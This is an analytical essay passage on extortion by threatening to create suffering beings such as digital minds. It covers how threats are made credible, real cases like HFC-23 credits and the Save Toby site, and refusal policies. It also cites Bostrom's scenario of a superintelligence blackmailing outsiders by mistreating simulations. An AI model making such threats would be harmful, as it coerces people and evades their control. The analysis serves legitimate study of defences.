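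It isn't clear that Alice would do better if she and Bob could predict each other perfectly. Baumann imagines two agents who can read each other's source code. The threatener might make no threat because it foresees that the target would refuse. But it is just as plausible that the threatener visibly commits to going ahead with the threat, and the target foresees this and gives in. Baumann finds no obvious solution even to this simplified case.

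A threatener can also show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. Threats to create victims suit this well, because Alice can choose how many to create. Suppose she creates ten of the hundred being-years for $50 and sends Bob the evidence. She spends that money whether or not he then pays, so the minimum chance of payment that makes the threat worthwhile rises from a third to about 34.5%. Her demonstration shows that she has the means and is willing to create some victims, but not that she would spend the other $450 after a final refusal. Baumann points out that nobody can carry out part of a threat now if all of it lies in the distant future. Anyone who threatens today to torture digital minds that nobody can yet build has this problem.

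### Reputation needs witnesses

Alice has a better reason to go ahead if she plans to threaten other people after Bob, because carrying out this threat would make her later ones more credible than backing down would. Each later target who pays instead of refusing is worth $1,500 to her, because she gains $1,000 and saves the $500 she would have spent on carrying out the threat. Punishing Bob is therefore worth the $500 it costs if it leads to at least a third of an extra payment on average. For example, making each of her next ten targets four percentage points more likely to pay would be enough.

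Baumann also expects that following through will usually hurt the threatener's reputation, since other people become less willing to cooperate with her. A woman who breeds creatures to torment them, for example, would probably struggle to find business partners. Baumann allows that a mafioso or a school bully may gain standing by following through.

Some people might retaliate against Alice as well as avoid her. In one of Baumann's examples, Bob has a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, pressing hers in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Her potential gain falls from 2 times her potential loss to 0.4 times, and the threat ratio falls from 20 to 4.4. If she threatens to create suffering instead, the same reply again leaves her potential gain at 0.4 times her potential loss, but the threat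 ratio only falls from 200 to about 40. Bob would still have good reason to fear her, but his reply protects him by making the threat a bad bet for Alice, who would now need a 71% chance of payment to break even. Anybody else who could take $2,000 from her in response, such as a court or an angry dog lover, would have the same effect.

These reactions depend on somebody finding out. If Alice builds the beings in secret, she can carry out the threat without fear of retaliation. But then her later targets can't learn what she did either, so she loses her reputational reason for doing it. If she did nothing after Bob refused, nobody would take her later threats less seriously. She could tell only the people she plans to threaten next, but they would hate what she did, and some of them would go to the police. Secrecy therefore gives Bob a reason to doubt that she'll carry out the threat.

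### Proving that somebody would suffer

Alice also has to convince Bob that the beings would exist, that they would suffer, and that his money would prevent it.

If Alice threatens to breed dogs, she can show Bob the kennels, and few people doubt that dogs can suffer. A threat involving digital minds is harder to make believable. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison and mistreat them invisibly inside a private computer, and that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. This secrecy helps Alice avoid detection, but it also makes it hard to give Bob evidence. A video proves very little, since she could have faked it. If she lets him examine the computer, he also learns where it is and can send the police there.

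One of their proposals might solve this problem for her. They imagine a digital inspector that has full access to private hardware, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its other memories. They intend it for protection, but a threatener could invite such an inspector to confirm that her victims exist without revealing anything else. Bob would have to trust the inspector, and they suggest making its source code public so that everyone can check how it works.

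Even full access wouldn't settle whether the beings suffer. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, includes simulations run to make threats among those that could be catastrophic, but notes that catastrophic suffering can't arise in a simulation that is clearly without consciousness. Saad gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. Even if such simulations came to contain more conscious minds than there are humans, Saad would expect them to be outnumbered by simulations without conscious minds. Alice's simulation isn't a random one, since she has a reason to fill it with suffering, but she has just as much reason to fill it with convincing imitations of suffering beings.

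Bob can't be sure from the beings' behaviour that they suffer. Bostrom and Shulman describe a virtual animal controlled by an ordinary learning algorithm. It could cradle an injured limb and search its surroundings for virtual painkillers, which would meet the behavioural criteria that researchers use to identify pain in animals. They take this as some evidence that the algorithm has feelings that matter morally, but allow that it may lack a crucial internal feature. Alice herself may not know whether her creatures suffer. She might cause suffering by accident while trying to fake it, or try to cause it and fail.

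Yudkowsky's *Mindcrime* discusses a "nonperson predicate", a procedure that sorts computer programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". Its purpose is to keep an AI from running people by mistake, so it may put many harmless programs under "don't know" as long as it never clears a program that is a person. Bob could use it to expose some fakes, but Alice couldn't use it to prove her threat, because the best result she could get is "don't know". She needs a test that can return "definitely suffering", and building one would require knowing which properties are enough for suffering. Yudkowsky expects even the more modest nonperson predicate to be very hard to find.

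Bob also can't be sure what his money would buy. A kidnapper can hand over the hostage, but if Bob pays Alice, he sees nothing happen, just as he would have if she had been bluffing. She may still create the beings on another computer, or come back next week with the same demand.

Whether Bob's payment works may also depend on other people. Baumann describes the difficulty of threatening several people with the same values at once. Each has an incentive to refuse and hope that the others pay, and those who pay may see the threat carried out because somebody else refused. Suppose Alice demands $100 from each of ten altruists, including Bob, and promises to spare the beings only if all ten pay. If each of the other nine has an independent 80% chance of paying, all nine will pay only about 13% of the time, so Bob would probably be wasting his $100.

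### How far doubt protects the target

Let *p* now be Bob's probability that Alice creates the suffering if he refuses, and *r* his probability that she creates it even if he pays. If the suffering would be a loss of *L* by his values and she demands *D*, he should pay when (*p* − *r*)*L* is greater than *D*.

In the running example, *L* is $100,000 and *D* is $1,000. If payment would certainly stop her, Bob should pay as soon as *p* is above 1%, so he can have a reason to give in even when he is almost sure that she is lying. If payment might not stop her, what matters is how much it would lower the probability that she carries out the threat. If she seems so cruel that he puts that probability at 30% whether or not he pays, he should keep his money, even though he expects a great deal of suffering. He has more reason to pay somebody whose *p* is only 2% if payment would reduce it to zero.

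The 1% threshold depends on Bob's willingness to give $1,000 to prevent a single being-year. For a consistent altruist who could give to the $10 charity, paying Alice is no better than donating even if he fully believes her, so any doubt makes refusing the better choice.

Naming a bigger number may not help Alice overcome this doubt, although it could help when Bob doubted that her beings can suffer. Writing a larger number in a letter takes no extra effort if she is bluffing, so he has reason to trust the larger threat less. If he finds the threat a tenth as believable whenever the number grows tenfold, his expected loss doesn't change.

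Fake threats are also cheaper to make than real ones. Suppose a convincing fake video costs $50, and the person who sends it never creates anybody. The fraud is profitable if more than one target in twenty pays, whereas a real threatener needs more than one in three. We should therefore expect frauds to outnumber real threateners, and Bob should lower *p* accordingly. If nine threats in ten are fake, *p* is 10%, which is still high enough to make a single payment look worthwhile if Bob would give $1,000 to prevent a being-year. But he has only $10,000, so after paying ten such people he would have nothing left, and on average he would have bought off one real threat.

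### Threats that look like trades

Alice could avoid several of these difficulties by claiming that she wants to create the beings for her own reasons. Suppose she tells Bob that she is about to run a hundred suffering minds for research and will drop the project for $1,000. If this is true, she doesn't need a machine, a deposit or a reputation to convince him that she will go ahead, because she already prefers to. By the no-demand baseline she is offering a trade, like the neighbour who loves loud music, and Bob may be glad to pay.

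Ord explains why Bob would find this claim hard to check. In his main example of a moral trade, Victoria is a vegetarian and Paul eats meat but cares a lot about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks this makes the world better than the default, which is what would happen without the trade. Both need what Ord calls factual trust, the confidence that the other person is keeping to the bargain. They also need counterfactual trust, the confidence that the other person would have acted differently without it. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's donations don't change what he eats.

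People can support factual trust with receipts, regular checks and penalties. Ord thinks contract law can't do the same for counterfactual trust, and that long agreements make the problem worse because it is harder to predict what somebody would otherwise have been doing years later. Even Paul can't be sure what he would have done. The problem rarely comes up when someone buys vegetables, because the greengrocer is very unlikely to have given them away. Ord says the problem is smallest when the agreement covers a short period, such as a year, and the parties are friends or people of known moral character, whereas Alice is a stranger who stands to make $1,000 by lying.

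Bob can be wrong about her in two ways. If she would have created nobody after a refusal, his payment prevents no suffering, and *p* already accounts for that risk. But even when *p* is 100%, he may not know whether she would have created the beings if nobody had been able to pay her. If she wouldn't have, his payment does prevent suffering, but he has mistaken a threat for a trade, and by giving in he has taught her that threats work.

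Bob could ask whether Alice ran suffering minds before anyone offered her money, or whether her research would go just as well with minds that don't suffer. A patient threatener can prepare for these questions. In one of Ord's examples, a man who gives animals no moral weight starts eating meat so that somebody will pay him to stop. By the time someone makes an offer, he really is a meat eater, and his record supports his story. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in any area where they strongly believed that offers made things worse. This is less reassuring in Bob's case, because Alice brings the proposal to him and he may never find out that it was a threat.

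Such a threat might be especially plausible coming from an artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "mind crime" for moral harm that takes place among the processes an AI creates within itself. In one of his scenarios, the harm is a side effect of research. An AI runs trillions of conscious simulations to better understand human psychology, and may destroy them once it has learned all it can from them, as scientists do with lab rats. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might threaten to mistreat sentient simulations, or commit to rewarding them, "in order to blackmail or incentivize various external agents". It might also create simulations to make outsiders unsure where they are, as the AI in Armstrong's thought experiment tries to do to Dave. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017)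 also mentions that an AI could create and mistreat minds as a form of blackmail.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is. His two kinds of motive are hard to tell apart from outside. An AI that could plausibly want a trillion simulated people for research could also ask for payment to stop running them. An outsider would have to know a great deal about its research to judge whether it would have run them without the prospect of payment.

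### What cheap copying would change

If digital minds are possible and copying makes them cheap enough, a being-year that now costs Alice $5 might cost half a cent. Her threat to Bob would then cost 50 cents to carry out, and it would be worth making if about one target in two thousand paid. Once somebody had built the first mind that can suffer, demonstrations would cost almost nothing. Someone faking the threat would save only 50 cents by not creating the victims, so the higher cost of real threats would no longer give Bob a reason to assume that most are fake.

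Alice would still gain nothing directly by going ahead after a refusal, but a much weaker motive, such as spite or a slight boost to her reputation, would now be enough. Copying wouldn't help her prove that the beings suffer, because if Bob doubts that a program can feel anything, he has the same doubt about a million copies of it. It would be harder for her to show that payment stops the suffering, because she could delete the minds in front of him and keep copies elsewhere. Other people would presumably disapprove as much as before if they found out.

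The baseline problem would probably get worse if running the minds became very cheap. An expensive project needs a strong motive, so Bob can be suspicious if Alice claims to be spending a fortune on research that nobody has heard of. But if the project costs almost nothing, idle curiosity is enough to explain it.

Copying the threatener might affect a threat's credibility more than copying the victims. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some AIs have goals that don't refer to themselves, and that copies of such an AI have identical motives and provide much data for predicting how other copies will behave. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI had each made a threat, been refused, and carried it out despite having nothing to gain. Bob would then have good reason to believe the next copy's threat, but he could safely ignore it if none of the thousand had followed through.

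## Real cases in which harm was produced or threatened to obtain payment

There seems to be no documented case of anyone doing exactly what Alice does. But people have produced harm to earn money by removing it, and have threatened harm that only strangers would mind. How closely these cases resemble a threat by creation depends on whether anyone made an explicit demand, whether the harm would have happened without the prospect of payment, and whether the payer owned anything at risk.

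### Waste gas made to be destroyed

In the best-documented case, factories produced a greenhouse gas to sell credits for destroying it. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a coolant for refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, a tonne of HFC-23 at first counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that destroyed one tonne could sell 11,700 credits, each of which let the buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. In its 2011 press release *China’s greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that destroying the gas cost €0.17 per credit and that the average credit sold for €12. At those prices, a factory could destroy a tonne of HFC-23 for about €2,000 and sell the credits for about €140,000.

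*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examines one of the two Kyoto credit schemes, the one for projects in countries with their own emission targets. It reports an analysis by Schneider and Kollmuss of four plants at two Russian sites that produced HFC-23 or SF6, an even more potent greenhouse gas, as waste. Schneider and Kollmuss used the projects' own documents and monitoring data to compare how much waste gas the plants generated before and after they could profit from generating more.

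Two of the three projects at these sites began with safeguards meant to stop operators from earning more by making more waste. In June 2011, both projects dropped these safeguards, retroactive to January 2010. In the second quarter of 2011, their waste output jumped far above anything the plants had previously recorded or projected, and it stayed high. The third project never had any safeguards, and its waste output also rose above historical levels once the project could earn credits.

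Most of this increase came from a higher ratio of waste to product rather than from higher sales of the useful products. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015) reports that waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%. Operators normally have a reason to keep waste low, because a well-run HCFC-22 process yields less HFC-23 and more coolant. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits issued to them for the periods without safeguards. At €10 each, a little below the price in mid-2011, the excess credits would have been worth about €300 million.

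Some of the extra gas may have existed only in the projects' reports. Kollmuss and colleagues found periods in which projects reported destroying more HFC-23 than they had generated. The SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory never showed more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. The researchers still conclude that operators probably made more waste to earn more credits. Operators would have earned the same money from a false report as from a real increase, just as Alice would earn the same from a convincing fake.

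Buyers also had trouble finding out what the plants would have done without credits. According to the original documents for two of the projects, the plants had already been destroying part of their HFC-23. In 2011 the projects declared this inaccurate and said the plants had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each account.

Nobody in Russia had to threaten anyone, because the scheme already promised to pay for every tonne destroyed. The extra waste was still new harm by the no-demand baseline, or would have been if the plants had released it. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, explains that the plants destroyed the extra gas, but the climate was still harmed because the countries and firms that bought the credits could then emit more carbon dioxide. Russia was supposed to give up one emission allowance for each credit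 it issued, which would normally have forced it to make deeper cuts elsewhere. It had so many spare allowances after the collapse of Soviet industry that it did not need to make those cuts.

Most of the buyers wanted cheap permission to emit, which was valuable because governments had limited emissions. The buyers didn't own anything that the Russian plants endangered, and most weren't acting out of concern for anyone. The governments did care about the climate, but partly because their own citizens depend on it. The case is therefore weaker evidence about impartial altruists than it first appears, though it does show that a public commitment to pay for less harm can lead people to produce more of it.

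The other Kyoto scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, paid for projects in developing countries and had the same problem. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that HCFC-22 plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. According to EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, the scheme's board cut the credits these projects could earn by two-thirds in late 2011, but this still left an incentive to make the gas.

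In *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015), Schneider says that the flood of questionable credits also contributed to a collapse in prices, which may have harmed projects that really needed the money. Something similar could happen to the moral trades Ord describes if people stopped paying others to do less harm because they could no longer tell who had planned to do so anyway.

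### The warning about venting

Eleven of the 19 HFC-23 projects in the Clean Development Mechanism were in China. In December 2010, after the scheme's board decided to revise the rules, Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) accused China of threatening to release HFC-23 unless developed countries kept paying. The accusation returned in November 2011, after the European Union had decided to stop accepting credits from these projects from May 2013. Xie Fei, an official at the fund that manages China's income from the scheme, told a reporter that without trading "they'll stop incinerating the gases", and said that almost all the big Chinese producers had told him this.

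The Environmental Investigation Agency called this blackmail. Xie said in Dialogue Earth's *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas* (2011) that he had only passed on the firms' views and that "it was not a threat." He asked why a firm would destroy the gas if it was neither paid nor legally required to.

By the no-demand baseline, he had a good case. Factories usually release HFC-23 into the air if they have no legal duty or other incentive to destroy it, so firms that stopped destroying it when the payments ended would be doing what they would have done if they had never been paid. The firms had been making extra gas, but they would have no reason to keep doing so once nobody paid for its destruction, so most of the vented gas would be a normal by-product of making coolant. An exception would be any factory that opened only because of the credits and kept running after they ended.

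The firms' claim that they couldn't afford the cost is harder to believe. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Dialogue Earth that Chinese projects had generated 256 million credits, worth over €1.6 billion even at that month's record low price, and that destroying the corresponding gas would have cost about €43.5 million. The group also says that China had blocked a proposal to pay the actual costs of destroying HFC-23 at plants outside the scheme. If so, China was holding out for a high price, but a high price doesn't turn an offer into a threat, just as the music lover next door would still be making an offer if he asked for twenty-nine dollars instead of ten.

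Perry objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that coolant manufacturers should pay to clean up their own waste. Compared with what the firms ought to do, the warning looks like a threat, as the slave owner's proposal does in Nozick's example. The HFC-23 case therefore includes both new harm and something close to a demand, but the two were separate. Nobody made a demand when the plants produced the extra gas, and the gas the firms said they would release was mostly gas they would have produced anyway.

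### The economists' drummer

Economists had argued about this kind of incentive long before the carbon schemes existed. In 1960 Ronald Coase proposed that people can often settle nuisances by bargaining. If bargaining is free and everyone knows who has which rights, they will reach an efficient result whoever holds those rights. This became known as the Coase theorem. Suppose a man would give thirty dollars for a quiet evening and his neighbour enjoys ten dollars' worth of loud music. If the neighbour has a right to make noise, the man pays him to stop. If the man has a right to quiet, the neighbour can't offer enough to buy it. The evening is quiet in either case, and the law only determines whether the man has to pay for it. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes the theorem as one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics.

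The extortion objection to the Coase theorem is that people may start a nuisance just to be paid to stop. Medema (2016) traces it to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that bargaining over nuisances would let people collect bribes by threatening to create harmful activities or businesses. The dispute over the objection included G. A. Mumey's 1971 re-examination of the theorem and Demsetz's *When Does the Rule of Liability Matter?* (1972), and was still going on in 1978.

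A defender of the theorem can point out that extortion doesn't have to waste anything. If a neighbour who dislikes drumming threatens to drum all night, and the man pays him ten dollars not to, the payment may be unjust, but the street stays quiet. As before, the law only determines who ends up with the ten dollars.

But the neighbour may first have to buy a $200 drum kit to make his threat credible. He earns that back after twenty quiet evenings, which gives other people on the street a reason to buy kits too. They will keep buying until another kit would no longer pay for itself, and the drums will go unused. If the law had given the man a right to quiet, nobody would have bought a kit. The law therefore affects how people use their resources, even though the evenings are equally quiet under either rule.

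If bargaining cost nothing and the man could identify every potential drummer, he could reach an agreement with all of them before any went to the shop, and the theorem would hold. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that economists in the 1960s and 1970s reached different conclusions about extortion because they used different assumptions in their models, including different views of what the theorem itself assumes. Bob's situation fits the pessimistic models better, since anybody with a few hundred dollars and a building could threaten him, and he can't sign contracts with everyone.

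The Russian plants show that the worry about invented nuisances is justified in practice, though they differ from the drummer. The man pays his neighbour for silence, so the neighbour never has to play. The carbon schemes paid for destroying gas, so a plant had to generate the gas, or at least claim that it had, before it could earn anything. Anyone who pays only to rescue existing victims likewise gives threateners a reason to create victims first. The Bob who holds a strict person-affecting view does this, because he ignores Alice's threat on Monday and pays on Wednesday, when the beings exist.

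### The rabbit

The owner of a rabbit named Toby used the Save Toby website to explicitly demand $50,000 from people who had no property at stake. However, he threatened an animal that already existed rather than threatening to create a new victim.

The June 2005 deadline passed without the $50,000, and Toby survived. *What Happened to Toby the Rabbit?*, a post on Goldman's personal blog, reports that the owners blamed the payment company PayPal for refusing to deal with them, then promised to spare Toby if people bought their forthcoming book. Sachs gives the new deadline as 6 November 2006. The owners did what Bob would hope for from Alice, first failing to carry out the threat and then making it again with different terms.

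It is hard to tell how much the owners earned. The site showed a total of $16,380.18 on 1 March 2005, but the fact-checking site Snopes says the figure was periodically raised to make it look as if people were giving. The Irish Examiner's *Website demands cash to save bunny from pot* attributes the claim that the site had made thousands of dollars to the owner. The House Rabbit Society, an animal welfare group, thinks the site was most likely a hoax, but that people evidently sent in thousands of dollars. If both are true, the owners earned a fair amount of money from a threat that required little more than some photographs and a web page.

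Other people copied the idea. Snopes describes a site whose operator demanded a million euros to spare Bernd, a rabbit he said he had found outdoors on a rainy night. The same rabbit then appeared on a third site as Fluffy, with a ransom of $1,000. This fits the earlier expectation that fake threats would outnumber real ones, although three websites are too few to support a general conclusion.

Angry pet lovers threatened the site, and PayPal eventually closed the account that received the donations. Sachs proposed a new offence of "extortionate destruction". Owners would still be allowed to destroy their property, but not to threaten to do so to extract money from people who value it.

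Other readers found the outrage odd. Goldman, in *SaveToby.com*, noted that people eat rabbits every day and called the site "just the Coase Theorem in action". An article in the Harvard Law Record, a student newspaper, told readers to become vegetarian instead of sending "extortion money", because thousands of cows, pigs and chickens deserved to live just as much. A consistent altruist would respond this way, but the people who paid were presumably moved by Toby's pictures and name.

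### Why nobody extorts vegans

Factory farms make large numbers of animals suffer cheaply, and millions of people care about this, some of them very deeply. Yet nobody seems to threaten to torment animals unless vegans pay, apart from a few threats against rabbits that were probably hoaxes.

One reason may be that vegans have little to offer as a group. They live all over the world, most of them aren't rich, and they have no shared fund or leader who could agree to a demand. Someone could influence them by threatening to harm animals, but few people have a strong reason to want to influence vegans in particular. A company that wanted a planning permit, for example, would have to threaten the mayor, who may well eat meat and be less moved by a threat to animals.

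When there are many targets, each can also leave the payment to others. Suppose each of 5,000 people would give $50 to prevent some act of cruelty if it depended on that person alone. Alice demands $25,000, a tenth of what they would give in total, so 2,500 gifts of $10 would be enough. But a person's $10 makes a difference only if exactly 2,499 of the others give. Even if each of the others is as likely to give as not, the chance of this is about 1.1%. That chance is worth about 56 cents to someone who would pay $50 to prevent the act, so each person should keep the $10.

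This gives more protection to people who care moderately than to people who care a great deal. Someone who would give $1,000 to prevent the cruelty values the same 1.1% chance at about $11, so she should send the $10. Alice can also avoid the problem by setting a price for each animal, so that every payment spares one. The carbon schemes worked this way, since each credit had its own price and no buyer had to wait for others. The Save Toby demand was for a single large sum, yet some people still seem to have contributed, so leaving it to others can't be the whole explanation.

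The law and public anger are also obstacles. In many countries, tormenting animals for a ransom would be a crime, and even Toby's owner lost his PayPal account over a threat to do something legal. A threatener could stay within the law by raising extra hens under ordinary factory-farm conditions, but she would only be adding a few sheds to a huge industry, and a vegan with $1,000 could probably do more good by giving it to a campaign against cages. Vegans have better uses for their money than paying her because there is already an enormous amount of suffering that is cheap to prevent. If that suffering had been dealt with, Alice's hens would be a more serious problem.

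Perhaps many vegans also see that paying would invite more threats, but that alone doesn't explain why so few people have tried such threats. The owners of the rabbit websites evidently thought some animal lovers would pay, and they seem to have been right.

The HFC-23 schemes faced none of the obstacles that a threatener faces with vegans. Large buyers had plenty of money, the law encouraged them to spend it, each payment bought something separate, and for several years few people were angry. The contrast suggests that the obstacles matter together, but it can't show how much effect any one of them would have alone.

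### The missing combination

None of these cases combines an explicit demand, victims created for the purpose, and payers who had nothing of their own at risk. The Russian plants come closest to creating victims, but they made gas, not beings that could suffer. An engineer who raises the waste rate and then burns the waste may not think he is hurting anyone. He might refuse to breed an animal to torment it, even for the same money, so we can't use the HFC-23 figures to estimate how many people would do what Alice does.

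Save Toby is a closer match in what was demanded and who paid, and it suggests that some people will pay to protect an animal they have never met. But Toby's owners never carried out their threat, so the case provides no evidence that a threatener would go ahead after a refusal.

The record may also be missing successful threats. Researchers could study the Russian plants because Kyoto projects had to report their output, though some of the monitoring reports were unavailable. Toby's owners needed publicity to reach enough donors. A threat to one wealthy person could stay private, especially if he paid and was ashamed of it. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against public threats to many people than against private threats to a few.

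The conditions that protect vegans from such threats also don't protect everyone who shares their values. If a rich country adopted strong protections for animals or digital minds, a hostile government could threaten to mistreat them on its own territory. The rich country would have money to pay and a leader who could agree to a demand, and the hostile government wouldn't have to worry about its own police.

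## Refusal, prevention and deflection as defences

Someone afraid of thieves can lock their garage, move their money abroad or take out insurance. None of this protects Bob from Alice, because she can create suffering without touching anything he owns. If she carries out her threat and an insurer compensates him, the beings she creates will suffer just as much. Insurance that covered ransoms would make things worse, since Alice could then demand more than the $10,000 he has.

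Locking up money helps Bob only if he can't get to it himself, for example if it's in a trust he can't open. But this is a way of refusing in advance, and like having no money, it doesn't protect him from a threatener who wants him to do something other than pay.

People in Bob's position can also refuse demands as a matter of policy, stop anyone from creating the victims, or give threateners something harmless to threaten instead.

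### A policy of never paying

Alice's threat is worth making only if she thinks Bob's chance of paying is above one third, so if she knows he never pays, she has no reason to make it.

But once Alice has made the threat and will certainly carry it out, refusing is worse by Bob's own values, because paying costs him $1,000 while refusing lets something happen that he minds as much as losing $100,000. A causal decision theorist will therefore pay, and Alice can foresee this. Under updateless decision theory, as Baumann explains in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation it might face, instead of the best option at each moment. "Never pay" can be the best policy because it makes threats rarer, even though Bob must let the beings suffer if Alice threatens him anyway.

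A policy of refusing leaves the target better off only if it makes threats much rarer. Suppose Bob would receive ten demands for $1,000 if he were known to pay, and would lose all $10,000 he has. If he is known to refuse, each threat that somebody still makes and carries out costs him the equivalent of $100,000. Refusing is then better only if he expects fewer than 0.1 such threats, so the policy has to prevent more than 99% of them. It can prevent fewer and still be worthwhile if ransoms pay for threats against other people. If Alice spends just $50 of each $1,000 on creating beings when her other targets refuse, she creates ten more being-years of suffering, which Bob counts as a $10,000 loss. Each payment then costs him $11,000 in all, and his policy needs to prevent only about 89% of the threats.

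The decision is easier for a consistent altruist, who could do as much good by giving the $1,000 to the $10 charity. For him, refusing is no worse than paying even if it deters nobody, and any threat it does deter is a gain.

Bob also has to convince threateners that he will refuse. People who would give in at once can still announce that they never give in, so Alice has little reason to believe an announcement. She might believe Bob if he had refused other threats, but he can build that record only by letting some threateners carry out their threats. He could also hand the decision to somebody less caring. An impartial population is safer from the aliens with a man like Thud in charge, although he might also not care about suffering that he could easily prevent.

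### How refusal fails

We can see the limits of refusal by supposing that Alice and Bob each choose a policy without knowing the other's. Alice either leaves Bob alone or commits to threatening him and carrying out the threat if he refuses. Each cell lists Alice's result first, then Bob's.

| | Bob's policy is to pay | Bob's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits to the threat | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$100,000 |
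| Alice leaves him alone | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob could do better by changing policy alone. In one, Alice makes threats and Bob gives in. In the other, Bob would refuse and Alice leaves him alone. Game theory doesn't determine which one they will reach, since that depends on what each expects of the other. If Alice expects Bob to give in and he expects her to be deterred, she will threaten, he will refuse, and both will get their worst outcome.

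An honest mistake by either Alice or Bob can lead Alice to carry out her threat. Suppose Bob never pays, but Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that he will. She expects to make $100 on average (40% of $1,000 minus 60% of $500), so she threatens him, he refuses, and she creates the beings. Bob's policy of never paying didn't deter her because she didn't know about it. Bob can also be the one who is mistaken, if he refuses because he wrongly thinks she is bluffing.

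A threatener may also commit before looking at the target's policy. Alice could build a machine that she can't stop and only then write to Bob. If Bob made an exception for threateners who can no longer back down, those who knew about it would all build such machines, so his rule has to cover these cases too, even though refusing in them means certain suffering. An updateless Bob can accept this if most threateners check the target's policy first. But Alice can reason in the same way about her own policy. If she checks, Bob's policy may deter her, so she may prefer a policy of never checking. If enough threateners do this, refusing deters almost nobody, and Bob would do better to give in.

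Baumann sees a further danger in refusal. He calls a defence "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats less attractive, and counts a strong commitment never to give in as an example. Threateners lose by such a commitment, so they may punish targets for making it, to discourage others. They would do this by harming whatever the target cares about. Alice might create ten suffering beings just because Bob had announced his policy. Baumann still allows that threatener-hostile measures may turn out to be worthwhile.

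A policy of refusing these threats also raises a moral problem, because the people who adopt it don't suffer when it fails. A man who refuses to pay and loses his garage bears the loss himself, but Bob's policy may leave a hundred beings in agony. Those beings suffer even if Alice is mainly responsible, as Bazargan's account implies.

A government that refuses to ransom its kidnapped citizens has a partial answer to this objection. If refusing leads kidnappers to take far fewer people, every citizen may be safer under the policy, and someone who is later kidnapped could have agreed to it beforehand. Created victims couldn't have agreed on those grounds, because refusal works by preventing victims from existing and so never makes any of them safer. Bob has to defend his policy by saying that it reduces suffering overall. An impartial person may find that sufficient, but someone who thinks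 moral reasons must always concern what is better for particular individuals can't use this defence.

### What executed threats would cost

An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out, either because the target refused or because the threatener didn't believe the target had complied. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups with different values bargain.

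Let *e* be the share of all resources that goes into executed threats, and let *r* be the harm that each unit of those resources does, divided by the good that a unit does elsewhere. If a world without executed threats has a value of 1, a world with them has a value of (1 − *e*) − *re*, where 1 − *e* is the good that the remaining resources do and *re* is the harm from the threats. This value reaches zero when *e* is 1/(1 + *r*).

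| Harm per unit compared with good (*r*) | Value if 1% goes to executed threats | Share at which value reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.99% |

The top and bottom rows match the two cases in a footnote to Forethought's essay. If good and bad things weigh equally, spending 1% of resources on even the worst threats lowers the value of the future by two percentage points. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good things, the same 1% makes the future worse than nothing. MacAskill's estimate that bad things deserve four to ten times the weight of good things corresponds to the middle rows, as long as both take about the same resources to produce.

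The ratio *r* also depends on how well people use the remaining resources. Suppose a unit of resources spent on threats does ten times as much harm as the good a unit could do at best. If people achieve only a tenth of that good, *r* is 100 rather than 10, and spending 1% of resources on threats is enough to make the world slightly worse than nothing.

Other moral views don't fit this formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which views would still allow a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the value that was possible, if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of resources. The most favourable views put an upper limit on value, apply it after adding good and bad together, and don't weigh bad much more than good. On these views, they think a mostly great future seems likely. If good and bad have separate limits of similar size, a rich civilisation will probably reach both,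 because a small share of its resources is enough to reach the limit on bad. The future would then have zero net value at best. If only good has a limit, the future would probably be worse than nothing. If value has no upper limit, they think a mostly great future is uncertain, even if bad gets no extra weight.

They conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, but admit they haven't studied the problem deeply. Little has been written about it publicly, partly because researchers worry that spreading the idea could make threats more likely. The argument shows how bad a given amount of executed threats would be, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of *e*.

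The formula also helps to compare refusal with payment. Suppose that if altruists always paid, nobody would carry out a threat, but extortionists would gain half of all resources and spend them on things the altruists consider worthless. The world would then have a value of 0.5. Refusing gives a better result only if executed threats use less than 4.5% of all resources when *r* is 10, or less than 0.5% when *r* is 100. The more harm a threatener can do per dollar, the more reliably refusal has to deter her.

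### Inspecting the places where victims could exist

If nobody can create the victims, Bob doesn't need a policy for responding to threats to create them. Cruelty laws and farm inspections are familiar means of prevention for animals, but digital minds would be much easier to hide.

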